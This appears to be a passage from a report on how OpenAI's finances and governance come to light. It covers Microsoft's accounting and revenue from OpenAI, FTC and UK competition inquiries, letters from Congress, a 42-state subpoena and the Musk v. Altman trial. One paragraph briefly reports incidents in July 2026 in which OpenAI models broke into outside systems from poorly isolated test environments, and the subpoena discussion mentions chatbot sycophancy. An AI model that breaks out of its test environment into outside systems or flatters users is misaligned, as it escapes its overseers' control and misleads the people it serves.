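### Why the calculation stopped working

The October 2025 restructuring, which Microsoft calls a recapitalization, added a second item, a dilution gain, to the same line of Microsoft's accounts. Such a gain can arise when a company sells new shares at a high price, because an existing investor then owns a smaller percentage of a richer company. Suppose an investor holds 30% of a company with net assets of $10 billion, so its share is $3 billion. The company then sells $10 billion of new shares, which reduces the investor's stake to 27% but raises its share of the net assets to $5.4 billion. The investor books the $2.4 billion increase as a dilution gain, although the company hasn't earned anything.

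Microsoft reported that its investment in OpenAI added $7.6 billion to its net income in the quarter when OpenAI restructured. Dividing that figure by Microsoft's ownership stake now gives an absurd estimate of OpenAI's earnings.

| Quarter ending | Effect of OpenAI on Microsoft's pre-tax income | Stake used | OpenAI's result by simple division |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| September 2025 | –$4.1 billion | 32.5% | –$12.6 billion |
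| December 2025 | about +$10.0 billion | 27% | +$37 billion |
| March 2026 | –$19 million | 27% | –$70 million |
| June 2026 | about +$0.6 billion | 25% | +$2.4 billion |
| September 2026 | about +$0.3 billion | 25% | +$1.1 billion |

The March 2026 figure comes from the notes to Microsoft's accounts. The December and June figures are differences between its published totals for longer periods. The last row starts from the $207 million after-tax gain from OpenAI in Microsoft's newest results, *FY27 Q1*, and uses the same 25% tax rate.

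OpenAI's leaked accounts for 2025 show that it spent far more than it took in, and it did not earn $37 billion in the last three months of that year. Microsoft attributes its gain for the year to June 2026 mainly to dilution from the restructuring, but it doesn't publish its share of OpenAI's losses separately. The small amounts Microsoft has reported since January 2026 could therefore combine large losses with large dilution gains that nearly cancel them out. The restructuring, which om.co says gave Microsoft "a clean accounting event", made OpenAI's results much harder for outsiders to see.

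The old method might soon have failed anyway. An investor normally stops booking losses once they have reduced its investment to zero, unless it has promised to put in more money. Microsoft's equity-method investments totaled only $6.0 billion in June 2025, so it may not have been able to book many more quarterly losses as large as the next quarter's.

### Microsoft as OpenAI's supplier

Microsoft's sales to OpenAI have become a better source on OpenAI's finances than Microsoft's share of its losses. For years Microsoft disclosed little about either. Calcbench found no mention of OpenAI losses before the fiscal year that began in July 2024, and then only a vague reference to losses on equity-method investments, "including OpenAI". Tom's Hardware complained that Microsoft had not classed OpenAI as a related party, which would have triggered extra disclosure of the companies' dealings.

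The 2026 annual report does class it as one. Microsoft recorded $24.1 billion of revenue from OpenAI in the year to June 2026, and OpenAI owed it $6.0 billion at the end of that year. According to the leaked accounts, OpenAI paid Microsoft $17.2 billion in calendar 2025. That is reasonably consistent with the $24.1 billion, since Microsoft's year ended six months later and OpenAI was growing fast.

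*Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) reports that Microsoft's revenue from OpenAI reached $10 billion in the quarter to September 2026, about 11% of Microsoft's total. US accounting rules require a company to disclose when a single customer brings in 10% or more of its revenue. Microsoft had reported no such customer in March 2026, and OpenAI's share for the year to June was about 7%. Corden (2026), in *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI*, relays an estimate of OpenAI's share of Microsoft's AI revenue. The estimate varies with what counts as AI revenue, but Microsoft clearly depends heavily on OpenAI. In January 2026 Microsoft told investors that OpenAI also accounted for about 45% of Microsoft's $625 billion commercial backlog, which is work contracted but not yet delivered.

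These numbers can also be used to check the common criticism that AI companies' suppliers are buying their own sales by investing in their customers. By June 2026 Microsoft had invested $11.9 billion of a promised $13 billion in OpenAI. At the September quarter's rate, Microsoft earns that much revenue from OpenAI in less than four months. Most of the money OpenAI pays Microsoft must now come from OpenAI's customers and other investors, though some of those investors are also suppliers.

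The $6.0 billion that OpenAI owed is harder to interpret. It equals about 91 days of sales at the average rate for the year, or 55 days at the following quarter's rate. Microsoft's usual terms are 30 to 60 days. OpenAI might be paying late, have negotiated longer terms, or have bought much more in June than in the previous summer. Microsoft has not published the payment terms. It also does not separate OpenAI's cloud bills from the share of revenue that OpenAI pays it, so a reader cannot work out the price of either.

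### Amazon, Alphabet, Nvidia, Oracle and SoftBank

Amazon reports its stake in Anthropic at fair value. It recorded a pre-tax gain of $9.5 billion on the stake in the third quarter of 2025, around the time Anthropic raised money at a much higher valuation. The gain is evidence of what investors would pay for Anthropic, not of how its business was doing. Amazon also disclosed in its reports for that year that it sells Anthropic cloud services and chips, but it gave no revenue figure like the one Microsoft now gives for OpenAI.

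Alphabet is another large investor in Anthropic. In the first quarter of 2025 it reported an $8 billion unrealized gain on "a private company" that it did not name. Readers guessed that it was Anthropic. The investments note in Microsoft's 2026 report likewise gives only a total for its holdings in private companies outside the equity method, which rose from $2.9 billion to $12.4 billion in a year. These presumably include Anthropic, in which Microsoft had agreed to invest up to $5 billion.

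Nvidia discloses how much it relies on a few customers but doesn't name them. In the quarter to July 2025, two direct customers accounted for 23% and 16% of its revenue. Many of its direct customers build servers for others, so even their names might not reveal how many chips end up at OpenAI. Nvidia's filings can still correct the impression left by a press release. In September 2025, Nvidia announced plans to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, but in its quarterly report that November it warned that there was no assurance of a final agreement.

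Oracle's backlog rose from $138 billion to $455 billion in the three months to August 2025. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had agreed to buy about $300 billion of computing power over roughly five years, which would explain nearly all of the increase. By November, Oracle had also committed to $248 billion of leases, mostly for data centers, that had not yet begun and would run for 15 to 19 years. If these reports are right, Oracle will owe rent on some of the buildings for a decade or more after its biggest known contract ends.

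SoftBank discloses the size of its stake in OpenAI, which reached about 11% when it completed a $22.5 billion investment in December 2025. Part of the ¥2 trillion gain it reported for the quarter to September came from shares it had agreed to buy but had not yet paid for.

### What a bond or loan document adds

Lenders care more about whether an AI company will pay its bills than about how valuable it might become. Their documents therefore describe what secures the debt, which payments will service it, and what counts as a default. The interest rate also reflects how risky the lenders think the arrangement is.

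CoreWeave, a listed company that rents out AI chips, disclosed in its March 2025 prospectus that OpenAI had committed to pay it up to $11.9 billion through October 2030. That July, it borrowed $2.6 billion at four percentage points above a benchmark rate to buy equipment for its work for OpenAI. These disclosures show that the lenders depend on CoreWeave, which depends on OpenAI.

Financing documents can also reveal guarantees. In August 2025 TeraWulf, a small listed data-center company, disclosed that Google would cover up to $3.2 billion of lease payments if the tenant, the AI cloud company Fluidstack, failed to pay. In return Google received rights to buy about 14% of TeraWulf. The guarantee was one of the most important facts about TeraWulf's business but was small beside the $350 billion annual revenue of Google's parent, Alphabet, so a reader would have learned much more about it from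 TeraWulf's disclosures than from Alphabet's.

A listed borrower must file its material loan agreements but can redact parts of them. Many data centers, however, belong to private companies set up to own a single project. These companies often sell bonds under the SEC's Rule 144A, which allows resale to large institutions without public registration. The buyers receive a detailed offering memorandum, usually in confidence, while everyone else relies on summaries from credit-rating agencies and leaks to journalists.

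### Why partners publish totals and not terms

A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. For a partner's report, that means an investor in the partner, not in the AI company. Microsoft's shareholders need to know that 11% of its revenue depends on OpenAI, but the details of OpenAI's budget are less useful to them. A contract that could decide whether an AI company succeeds or fails may be too small for a much larger supplier to mention in its accounts.

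The rules on exhibits generally don't require a listed company to file a contract made in the ordinary course of business unless the company's business substantially depends on it. Selling cloud computing is ordinary business for Microsoft and Amazon, so they can report the revenue without publishing the contract. Officials can still demand the contract, as the Federal Trade Commission did in its inquiry into cloud partnerships.

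### The Bank of England's warning

The Bank of England's November 2026 Financial Stability Report called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", according to *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (Reuters, 2026). The largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds that year. The Bank is concerned that stress in one area could spread to others. For instance, if OpenAI fell behind on its payments, Oracle would still owe rent and CoreWeave would still owe its lenders.

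In a "circular" deal, a supplier finances its own customer. Some of Anthropic's chip and cloud suppliers did this when they bought its stock alongside the public offering. Such a deal can make sense for both sides, but it means investment and sales may fall together. Someone adding up the companies' separate announcements could also count the same money more than once.

Official efforts to fill in the missing data cover private finance in general, not just AI. In December 2025 the Bank of England began an exercise in which banks, private-equity firms and private lenders work through how they would react to a severe downturn. It should show where their exposures overlap. Taking part is voluntary, and the Bank plans to publish overall findings, not each firm's answers. The Financial Stability Board, which brings together regulators from the major economies, has a task force on gaps in data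 about lenders other than banks. The task force focuses mainly on what regulators can collect and share with each other. With better data of this kind, officials could see that many lenders depend on OpenAI, but the public might still not learn what OpenAI has promised to pay them.

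## Investigations by regulators and legislatures

Microsoft's accounts show that it earned $24.1 billion from OpenAI in a year, but they don't include the contracts behind that figure. Some officials can order a company to hand over its contracts. These officials can rarely publish what they receive, because the laws that let them demand commercial secrets generally also require them to keep those secrets confidential.

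### The FTC's orders to five companies

In January 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) voted 3–0 to study three partnerships: Microsoft's with OpenAI, and Amazon's and Google's with Anthropic. It sent orders to all five companies under Section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it require written answers about a company's business, management and relations with other companies. The commissioners can vote to start such a study without suspecting anyone of breaking the law.

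The FTC's *Order to File a Special Report* (2024) demanded:

- every agreement between the partners, including side letters, and the reasons for making it
- evidence of the company's influence over its partner, such as board seats, regular meetings, and any say over products, prices or staff
- studies that senior managers had seen of the partnership's effects, including on competition
- senior managers' documents since January 2022 on exclusivity, privileged access and limits on the partner's freedom to set prices
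- anything the company had given to other governments on these subjects

These demands covered much of what campaigners later asked OpenAI for in their open letters. An official of each company had to swear to the answers, and the company could redact documents only for legal privilege. The companies had 45 days to respond but were still providing information in September 2024, about eight months after the orders went out.

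If a company refuses, the FTC can have the Justice Department ask a court to order it to comply. The company also faces a fine of several hundred dollars a day, starting 30 days after a notice of default. The court order puts more pressure on a company like Microsoft, because the fine is too small to matter to it.

### What the staff report disclosed

FTC staff published their findings in January 2025. The FTC Act allows the agency to publish information from such a study when that serves the public interest, but not trade secrets or confidential commercial information. The staff therefore left out many names and blacked out passages. The main terms in the FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) were:

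| Term | What readers learned | What the staff withheld or left out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Equity | Amazon and Google held non-voting shares in Anthropic; Microsoft's profit from OpenAI was capped at a reported $92 billion | The nature of Microsoft's stake |
| Revenue shares | More than one partnership had them | The percentages |
| Consultation | At least one cloud company received advance notice of important decisions, and one had a say in certain matters | Which companies, and which matters |
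| Exclusivity | At least one developer had to keep its models on its partner's cloud equal to those it sold directly | Which developer |
| Cloud spending | Anthropic had promised at least $4 billion to Amazon and at least $3 billion to Google; OpenAI had promised "billions" to Microsoft | The figures in the contracts |

The dollar figures in the FTC staff report all came from press reports and the companies' own announcements. The FTC had demanded the contracts, yet its table of spending commitments lists only "billions" for OpenAI. The staff wrote that they knew of no public disclosure of the nature of Microsoft's ownership in OpenAI. They had presumably read the agreement that defines it, but weren't free to describe it.

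The study covered only three partnerships, so readers can sometimes infer which companies its anonymized findings describe. Anthropic was in two of the three, so if more than one partnership shared revenue, Anthropic must have been sharing it with Amazon, Google or both.

The equal-treatment term is the clearest example of a control right that no filing had revealed. It gives a developer's cloud partner power over product launches, even without a board seat. A developer bound by it could not release a new model through its own service before putting it on its partner's cloud, and could not keep a much better version for itself to attract customers.

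The staff also found that the partnerships involved circular spending, with suppliers financing their own customers. According to the published figures, Google had invested $2.55 billion in Anthropic and could expect at least $3 billion back in sales. Internal documents suggested that several of the companies saw their investments and cloud contracts as linked, although one of the cloud companies had said publicly that separate teams negotiated them. One company listed the chance of a large cloud commitment first among its strategic reasons for its partnership.

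The partners were much better informed than the public. At least one contract required the developer to share financial and performance data, and one cloud company looked at weekly revenue trends. Another described its partnership as a "crystal ball" for predicting what AI companies would need from data centers. These investors were also developing competing models.

Andrew Ferguson, then a commissioner and later the FTC's chairman, voted to publish the staff report. In the *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025), he acknowledged that some of the material was already public but thought the company documents added valuable insights. He objected to the report's last main section, on how the partnerships might affect competition, and advised readers to skip it or read it with "tremendous skepticism". He had a point, since the staff wrote that they had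 not analyzed those effects, but his objection doesn't apply to the evidence about the contracts.

The report's bigger weakness is that the deal terms soon changed. OpenAI's restructuring removed Microsoft's profit cap nine months after the report. Anthropic's prospectus later disclosed more about its current deals than FTC staff could disclose about the earlier ones.

In September 2025 the FTC used Section 6(b) again, sending its *Order to File a Special Report* (2025) to companies that offer AI companions to ask about advertising, safety and data handling. When the agency suspects a violation, it can instead issue a civil investigative demand, which is similar to a subpoena. In November 2023 the FTC made these demands easier to issue in AI cases for the next ten years. Such investigations are not public. If no case follows within a reasonable time, the U.S. Code lets the company ask for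 its documents back, although the agency may keep copies.

### Confidential merger filings in the United States

A large merger gives US officials another chance to see private contracts. Under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976, companies must notify the FTC and the Justice Department before they complete certain big acquisitions and include documents about the deal. As the FTC's *Formal Interpretation No. 10* explains, the law exempts these filings from freedom-of-information requests. It also forbids officials to publish them, except where they are relevant to an administrative or court proceeding. Officials who decide not to challenge a merger usually don't publish their reasons.

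The rule even keeps the filings from other officials. In the 1980s the attorney general of Texas asked the FTC for merger filings and argued that giving them to a state would not make them public. A federal appeals court disagreed. To get the filings anyway, Washington and Colorado passed laws in 2025 that require companies with enough business in the state to send it a copy of the federal filing. Washington, where Microsoft and Amazon have their headquarters, must also keep its copies confidential.

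Many AI deals never produce a filing. Buying non-voting stock generally doesn't require one, and Amazon's and Google's shares in Anthropic were non-voting. The FTC has used its study power to examine unreported deals before. In 2021 it reported that five big technology companies had completed 616 transactions over about a decade without having to notify it.

### Britain's decision on Microsoft and OpenAI

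The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) publishes its reasoning even when it takes no action. On March 5, 2025, it decided that Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI was not a merger it could review. It published the full text of the decision, *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025), six weeks later.

British merger law recognizes three levels of control:

- **Material influence** is the ability to affect a company's policy, for instance by vetoing proposals.
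- **De facto control** is the ability to determine that policy in practice.
- **De jure control** is a controlling interest, such as a majority of the votes.

"Policy" here means how the company behaves in the market, including its strategy and its ability to set and achieve commercial goals. The CMA considers votes, board seats and whether the company depends on the other party for money, computing power or distribution. No precise threshold separates influence from control.

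A merger can occur when an investor moves from material influence over a company to de facto control. Microsoft conceded that it had had material influence over OpenAI since 2019. By the time of the investigation, it was too late for the CMA to review Microsoft's acquisition of that influence, and the CMA had declined to open a case in early 2023, when Microsoft invested another $10 billion. The only remaining question was whether Microsoft had since gained de facto control. The CMA had begun looking into this in December 2023, after Microsoft helped Altman return as OpenAI's chief executive.

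The CMA concluded that Microsoft influenced Altman's return but didn't drive it. OpenAI's board gave Microsoft less than an hour's notice before announcing his dismissal. Microsoft then hired him and offered jobs to OpenAI's staff, and without that support he might not have been reinstated. But OpenAI's own executives and employees also put heavy pressure on the board, and Microsoft's views on the new directors were not decisive.

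The CMA found stronger evidence of influence in the commercial relationship. Microsoft had been OpenAI's only supplier of computing power and used its position as the largest investor to exert "considerable influence" over OpenAI's commercial policy. In 2023 OpenAI asked Microsoft about working with a company whose software competed with a Microsoft product, and the collaboration did not go ahead. Evidence against Microsoft's influence included OpenAI's new investors, its deal with Apple, and its launch of a version of ChatGPT aimed at Microsoft's business customers.

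The CMA concluded that Microsoft had "a high degree of material influence" over OpenAI but not control. It gave particular weight to changes the companies had announced in January 2025, which let OpenAI buy more of its computing power elsewhere. These changes weakened the case for control during the investigation, and the CMA might have found the question harder a year earlier. The CMA also said that it had no power to review the partnership, and that this finding did not clear the partnership of competition concerns.

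A footnote discloses that the 2019 and 2021 agreements gave Microsoft the right to appoint a director of OpenAI's nonprofit. Microsoft never used the right, and the 2023 agreements dropped it. OpenAI's tax return for 2024 describes a board that elects its own members, but for several years Microsoft, its largest commercial partner, could have appointed one of them.

The companies had asked the CMA to remove confidential material, which the published text replaces with empty brackets. Some of the gaps are easy to fill. The CMA removed the size of Microsoft's 2021 investment but left in the $13 billion total and the other two payments of $1 billion and $10 billion, so the missing number is $2 billion.

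Other gaps concern facts central to the case. OpenAI first told the CMA that Microsoft had neither influence nor control. In September 2024 it made a new submission about Microsoft's position over "five critical inputs", with examples of how Microsoft had used that position. The published version doesn't identify any of the five inputs. It also mentions but doesn't describe a right that Microsoft had under the 2023 agreement. A later footnote links a Microsoft investor protection to OpenAI's proposed restructuring, so the right may well have been some kind of veto.

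Microsoft and OpenAI had to provide these documents because the CMA can compel companies to answer its questions. Since January 2025, it has been able to fine a company up to 1% of its worldwide turnover for failing to comply. The maximum for Microsoft, which had revenue of $245 billion in its 2024 financial year, would have been about $2.5 billion.

In its decision, the CMA named the companies and explained its reasoning but removed many of the contract terms. The FTC staff report described more kinds of terms but often didn't name the companies they applied to. Even with both documents, a reader can't reconstruct any of the contracts. The European Commission also looked into Microsoft's investment under merger law, which is separate from its newer powers over AI models.

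### Letters and subpoenas from Congress

Any member of Congress can write to a company to ask for its contracts, but the company has no legal duty to reply. A subpoena is a legal order, and normally only a committee can issue one, either by vote or through a chair it has authorized. Members of the minority party can seldom get one.

If a company defies a subpoena, Congress has three ways to respond:

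- **Criminal contempt.** The full House or Senate votes to refer the case to the Justice Department, which decides whether to prosecute. The penalty is a fine of up to $100,000 and between one and twelve months in prison. Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, served four months in 2024 for defying a House committee.
- **A civil lawsuit.** The House or Senate asks a court to order compliance. This can take years, and a House subpoena expires when that Congress ends.
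- **Arrest by Congress itself.** The courts have upheld this power, but Congress has not used it since the 1930s.

Members of Congress have mostly sent AI companies letters. In April 2025, Senators Elizabeth Warren and Ron Wyden, both Democrats, wrote to Google and Microsoft about their partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI. That November, FedScoop reported that Warren had asked the Trump administration about any plans to subsidize AI companies. On January 28, 2026, Warren (2026) asked OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, similar questions. She cited reports that OpenAI had committed to more than $1 trillion of spending without making a profit, and asked for assurances that it would not seek an open-ended federal bailout. *Warren Presses OpenAI CEO on Spending Commitments and Bailout Requests* (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026) notes that OpenAI's chief financial officer had earlier suggested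 a government "backstop".

Warren's letter asked OpenAI for answers by February 13, according to *OpenAI Queried by Warren on Spending Plans, Bailout Requests* (Borter, 2026). No reply appears to be public. Her party was in the minority, so she could not follow up with a subpoena on her own.

A letter from the House Oversight Committee (2026) on May 8 carried more weight because the committee's Republican chairman, James Comer, can issue subpoenas. Comer was looking into Altman's investments in companies that did business with OpenAI. PYMNTS's *Sam Altman’s Investments Face Scrutiny From Oversight Committee* quotes him as saying he wanted to make sure that nobody had diverted charitable donations to raise the value of an executive's other holdings. He asked for a briefing on the audit committee that reviews directors' and officers' conflicts of interest, and for all documents about that committee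 since 2015. ArcaMax reports that he also asked for OpenAI's conflict-of-interest policies.

OpenAI had two weeks to produce up to eleven years of records, which could include details of insiders' deals that are missing from its tax returns. OpenAI does not appear to have published a response, though it may have given the briefing in private. Comer's committee does use subpoenas, and sent one to Pam Bondi, the US attorney general, in March 2026.

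One answer from OpenAI is partly public, though it concerned security rather than finances. On August 31, OpenAI replied to Representative Greg Casar's questions about the July 2026 incidents in which its models broke into outside systems. In his follow-up letter, Casar (2026) called the reply insufficient because OpenAI had not released the logs he wanted. It had pointed him to a conference presentation, a blog post and outside assessments. He still thought the reply revealed significant security errors, including poor isolation of the models under test. A voluntary answer can therefore be useful, even though the company chooses what to include.

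Unlike the FTC, Congress can publish almost anything it obtains, because the Constitution protects members from lawsuits over what they disclose in official proceedings. The FTC Act and the merger-filing law also let the FTC share confidential files with congressional committees, so a committee could ask the FTC, rather than the companies, for the partnership agreements. Few committees would publish a whole commercial contract, partly because companies would then fight the next request much harder.

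### The investigation by 42 states

On June 12, 2026, New York's attorney general served OpenAI with a subpoena as part of an investigation by 42 state attorneys general. OpenAI had submitted its confidential draft prospectus days earlier. The company told reporters that it was cooperating and took the concerns "seriously" (Stan, 2026, *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing*).

The subpoena covers advertising, how OpenAI attracts and keeps users, consumer and health data, and the treatment of minors and older people. It also covers the models, including sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily. Goddard (2026), in *OpenAI Investigated by State Attorneys General*, quotes this list from the Wall Street Journal. The list doesn't mention ownership, board powers or accounts, but it does include "company policies", which is broad enough to cover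 some governance questions. The advertising documents could show how OpenAI plans to make money from its free users.

Investigations like this generally rest on state consumer-protection laws, which prohibit deceptive business practices and, in most states, unfair ones. New York's attorney general can also act against repeated fraud or illegality by a business. These laws let an attorney general subpoena documents before deciding whether to sue. If the company refuses, the attorney general can ask a court to enforce the subpoena, and the company can ask a court to narrow it or throw it out.

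Unlike charity supervision, consumer law lets any state whose residents use ChatGPT investigate OpenAI, and it applies equally to Anthropic, Google and xAI. However, the documents an official demands under it must have some connection to how the company treats consumers. An official would find it hard to justify demanding a contract that gives Microsoft a veto over OpenAI's plans, unless OpenAI had misled its customers about who controlled it.

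New York can seek financial records more directly under the Martin Act, its securities fraud law. The attorney general can use the act to subpoena a company over misleading statements to investors, and doesn't have to prove intent to deceive in a civil case. OpenAI's sales of shares could fall under this law even before the company goes public. Nothing reported about the June subpoena suggests that New York has used the Martin Act in this case.

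The states normally keep the documents confidential while they investigate. The public tends to learn about them if the case ends in a settlement or a lawsuit, mainly through the passages officials choose to quote. California's November 2026 complaint, for example, criticized OpenAI's answers to the state's subpoenas but did not publish those answers.

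## Lawsuits and people inside the companies

Officials mostly keep what they collect during an investigation confidential, but American courts presume that the public may see the evidence in a case unless someone gives the judge a good reason to withhold it. Because of this presumption, the public heard testimony from the chair of OpenAI's safety committee in *Musk v. Altman* in May 2026.

### How a private email becomes a public exhibit

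To sue in federal court, a person needs standing, meaning a concrete injury that the defendant caused and the court can remedy. Belonging to "all of humanity" does not give someone standing. In California, the people who can enforce a charity's purpose are mainly the attorney general, the charity's own directors, officers and members, and anyone with a contractual or property interest in its assets. Elon Musk had left OpenAI's board in 2018, so he based his case on his donations. He argued that he gave the money on the understanding that OpenAI would remain a nonprofit, and that this created a charitable trust. OpenAI replied that the gifts were unconditional. In January 2026, according to Law360, the judge refused to dismiss Musk's claim that false promises had led him to donate $38 million.

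A plaintiff whose case survives that far gets discovery, in which each side can demand the other's documents, put written questions to it, and question witnesses under oath before trial (a deposition). The material only has to be relevant to a claim or defense, not legally privileged, and worth the cost of producing. If a company defies a court order to hand something over, the judge can make it pay the other side's costs, treat a disputed fact as proved, or even enter judgment against it.

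Almost none of the documents that the parties exchange in a lawsuit are public at first. A protective order usually lets the parties mark documents as confidential and bars them from using those documents outside the case. Often only the lawyers may see the most sensitive ones, so that a competitor who sues can't read them. A document normally becomes public only when one side files it with the court or shows it to the jury.

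A party that wants to keep a court filing secret has to file a motion to seal it. In the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals region that includes California, if the document is more than tangentially related to the merits of the case, the party must show "compelling reasons", backed by specific facts, that outweigh the public's interest in seeing it. Protecting a trade secret can qualify, but avoiding embarrassment or more lawsuits doesn't. For papers attached to a minor procedural dispute, "good cause" is enough. Anyone, including a journalist, can ask the judge to unseal a document.

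Musk's social media company, X Corp., tried and failed to keep a list of its investors secret. The federal court in San Francisco requires companies to list everyone with a financial interest in them, and X filed its list under seal. The journalist Jacob Silverman asked the court to unseal it, and the judge did so in August 2024. The list named nearly 100 investors, including Twitter's founder Jack Dorsey and the Saudi prince Alwaleed bin Talal, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press. The Ninth Circuit dismissed X's appeal a year later because the list was already widely available online. X was a private company, so its Form D notices would not have named these investors.

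### The claims and the verdict

Musk sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman in federal court in August 2024, and later added Microsoft as a defendant. He dropped his fraud claims two days before jury selection, according to AI Law Wiki. That left claims of breach of a charitable trust and unjust enrichment, plus a claim that Microsoft had aided the breach. He wanted up to $134 billion, which he had said should go to OpenAI's charity. He also wanted the court to undo the restructuring and remove Altman and Brockman.

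Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers split the trial into two phases. A jury would first advise her on liability, and she alone would then decide on remedies (Local News Matters). On May 18, 2026, after deliberating for about two hours, the nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. OpenAI had argued that any harm took place before 2021 (The American Bazaar). Gonzalez Rogers immediately accepted the finding and dismissed the claims, so the remedies phase never took place.

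The jury therefore never decided whether OpenAI had broken a promise to the public. The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a "calendar technicality"* (2026) reproduces the verdict form, which has answers only to the questions about timing. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, correctly told the Daily Journal that there was "no finding on breach of charitable trust." He also said that his evidence on it was strong, though this is the losing side's opinion.

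Musk said the next day that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit. Winning will be difficult because the date by which he should have known about the alleged wrong is a question of fact, and appeal courts rarely overturn a jury's findings of fact. Fortune (2026) reports that the judge said as much. No ruling on an appeal appears to be public. Musk also has antitrust claims against OpenAI and Microsoft remaining from the same lawsuit. Swift and Wilts (2026) report in *Musk turns to antitrust claims over OpenAI-Microsoft alliance after charity loss* that a July order could lead the court to consider them. Unresolved claims can delay an appeal, which normally has to wait until the trial court has decided all the claims.

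### What came out at the trial

OpenAI won the lawsuit Elon Musk brought against it, but the evidence stayed public. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* (2026) concluded that the case hurt both sides.

Zico Kolter, the safety committee's chair, gave the most useful testimony about governance. Outsiders knew that the committee could stop a model's release, but not whether it had ever tried. Kolter testified that it had "sort of formally requested a delay of models" twice. He said that on many other occasions, its requests for more data before a final review had led to delays. When asked about resistance from the company, he said there had been none.

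He did not say which models he meant, and Not For Private Gain complains that the public still lacks details of when and why the committee acted. The lack of resistance could mean either that OpenAI's managers respect the committee or that the committee has never asked them to give up much.

Kolter also said that about 200 people at OpenAI work on safety, in teams that cover guardrails, evaluations, alignment and other areas, according to courtroom reports by Lopatto and Field (2026). They work for the company, not for the nonprofit that is supposed to supervise it.

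A lawyer asked Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, whether the nonprofit had staff dedicated to AI safety research. Taylor answered that research and safety were the for-profit company's job, and he called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". Not For Private Gain cites this as a sign that OpenAI's leaders have a different idea of the nonprofit's job from the one in the restructuring agreements. One answer is weak evidence for that, since the question was about research and the nonprofit doesn't do any. Still, Taylor described the nonprofit without mentioning its power to halt a model's release. Altman described it similarly when he testified, telling the jury that OpenAI had created "this extremely large charity" (Fortune (2026)).

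The case also produced information about OpenAI's finances and board. OpenAI's tax return had disclosed that three people held profits interests but gave no names or amounts. *Elon Musk Loses Landmark Lawsuit Against OpenAI* notes that the trial revealed new details about the wealth of Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. Brockman testified that he had supported removing the AI safety researcher Helen Toner from the board, but Zeff reports in *I Actually Thought He Was Going to Hit Me* that he gave no reason. In an October 2025 deposition, Ilya Sutskever said he had sent the independent directors a 52-page memo about Altman's conduct before they fired Altman in 2023. He also said that in the days after the firing, the board discussed a merger in which Anthropic would have taken over OpenAI's leadership.

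Lawsuits also expose information about plaintiffs. Asked under cross-examination whether xAI had used OpenAI's models to train its own, Musk answered "Partly". His lawyers cited security in trying to stop the livestream while Shivon Zilis, a former OpenAI director who has four children with him, testified. Gonzalez Rogers found no "specific compelling concern" that justified stopping it.

### What stayed private

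These revelations can be partial. Musk's lawyers obtained Brockman's personal journal but put only some passages on the record. Authors and newspapers suing OpenAI over copyright then demanded the journal for their case in New York. In February 2026 OpenAI urged the judge there to reject the demand, calling it a "severe invasion of privacy", according to Law360.

The trial also did not make the most important governance contracts public. Four months after the verdict, Not For Private Gain, whose lawyers had read the transcript closely enough to cite it by page, was still asking for the wording of the safety committee's approval right and the board consent that defines the committee's powers.

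A request to seal an exhibit normally appears on the court's public docket, so the public can learn that the exhibit exists. Most of what companies hand over in discovery is never filed by either side, so it leaves no such record, and the protective order continues to cover it after the case ends.

A settlement can also keep information secret. In 2025 X and xAI sued Apple and OpenAI in Texas, alleging that the two had conspired to monopolize the market for AI chatbots. Apple settled in September 2026 on secret terms. OpenAI, which still faces a jury trial in March 2027, asked to see the terms, and the judge refused (AppleInsider's *OpenAI won't get to see terms of settlement between Apple and SpaceXAI* (2026)).

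### The trouble with relying on a plaintiff

Few people could have brought Musk's case. He had donated tens of millions of dollars, which gave him an argument for standing, and he could afford years of litigation against OpenAI and Microsoft at once. He also runs a competing AI company, and OpenAI argued throughout that he was mainly trying to damage a rival, as Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports. He could have been right about the charity even if that was his motive, but the public had no say in which questions his lawyers asked or when he might settle. The University of Western Australia's *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* concludes that private individuals are a poor means of enforcing nonprofit governance. They can also sue too late, since the documents that would have warned them may be private.

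What counts as relevant in a lawsuit depends on the legal claims. Gonzalez Rogers told the lawyers that this was "not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence" (ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*). Kolter's answers about delayed models became public because they had some bearing on whether OpenAI had abandoned its charitable purpose. A question about how well the company secures its test environments might not have been relevant to that claim.

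The parties to a lawsuit also select the evidence they present. David Schizer, Musk's expert on nonprofits, testified that OpenAI had departed from customary practice in several key areas. But Piedmont Exedra points out that the questions he answered assumed facts Molo expected to prove, for instance that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and falsely told others that it didn't need one. The jury never ruled on those facts, so Schizer's opinion still depends on Molo's assumptions.

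Brockman's journal was also quoted selectively. In one entry from 2017 he wrote that it would be wrong to "steal the non-profit" from Musk, which sounds like a confession. OpenAI published more of the text and argued that he had been writing about whether to force Musk off the board. But OpenAI, too, chose which extracts to publish. Its trial lawyers told The American Lawyer (2026) that they had aimed to show that Musk's line about stealing a charity "turned the truth on its head". Testimony under oath is better evidence than a press release, but the lawyers on each side still choose what to put in the trial record.

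### OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics

Discovery also reaches people who are not part of the lawsuit. A lawyer in a federal case can subpoena them without asking the judge first. OpenAI subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits this way in 2025.

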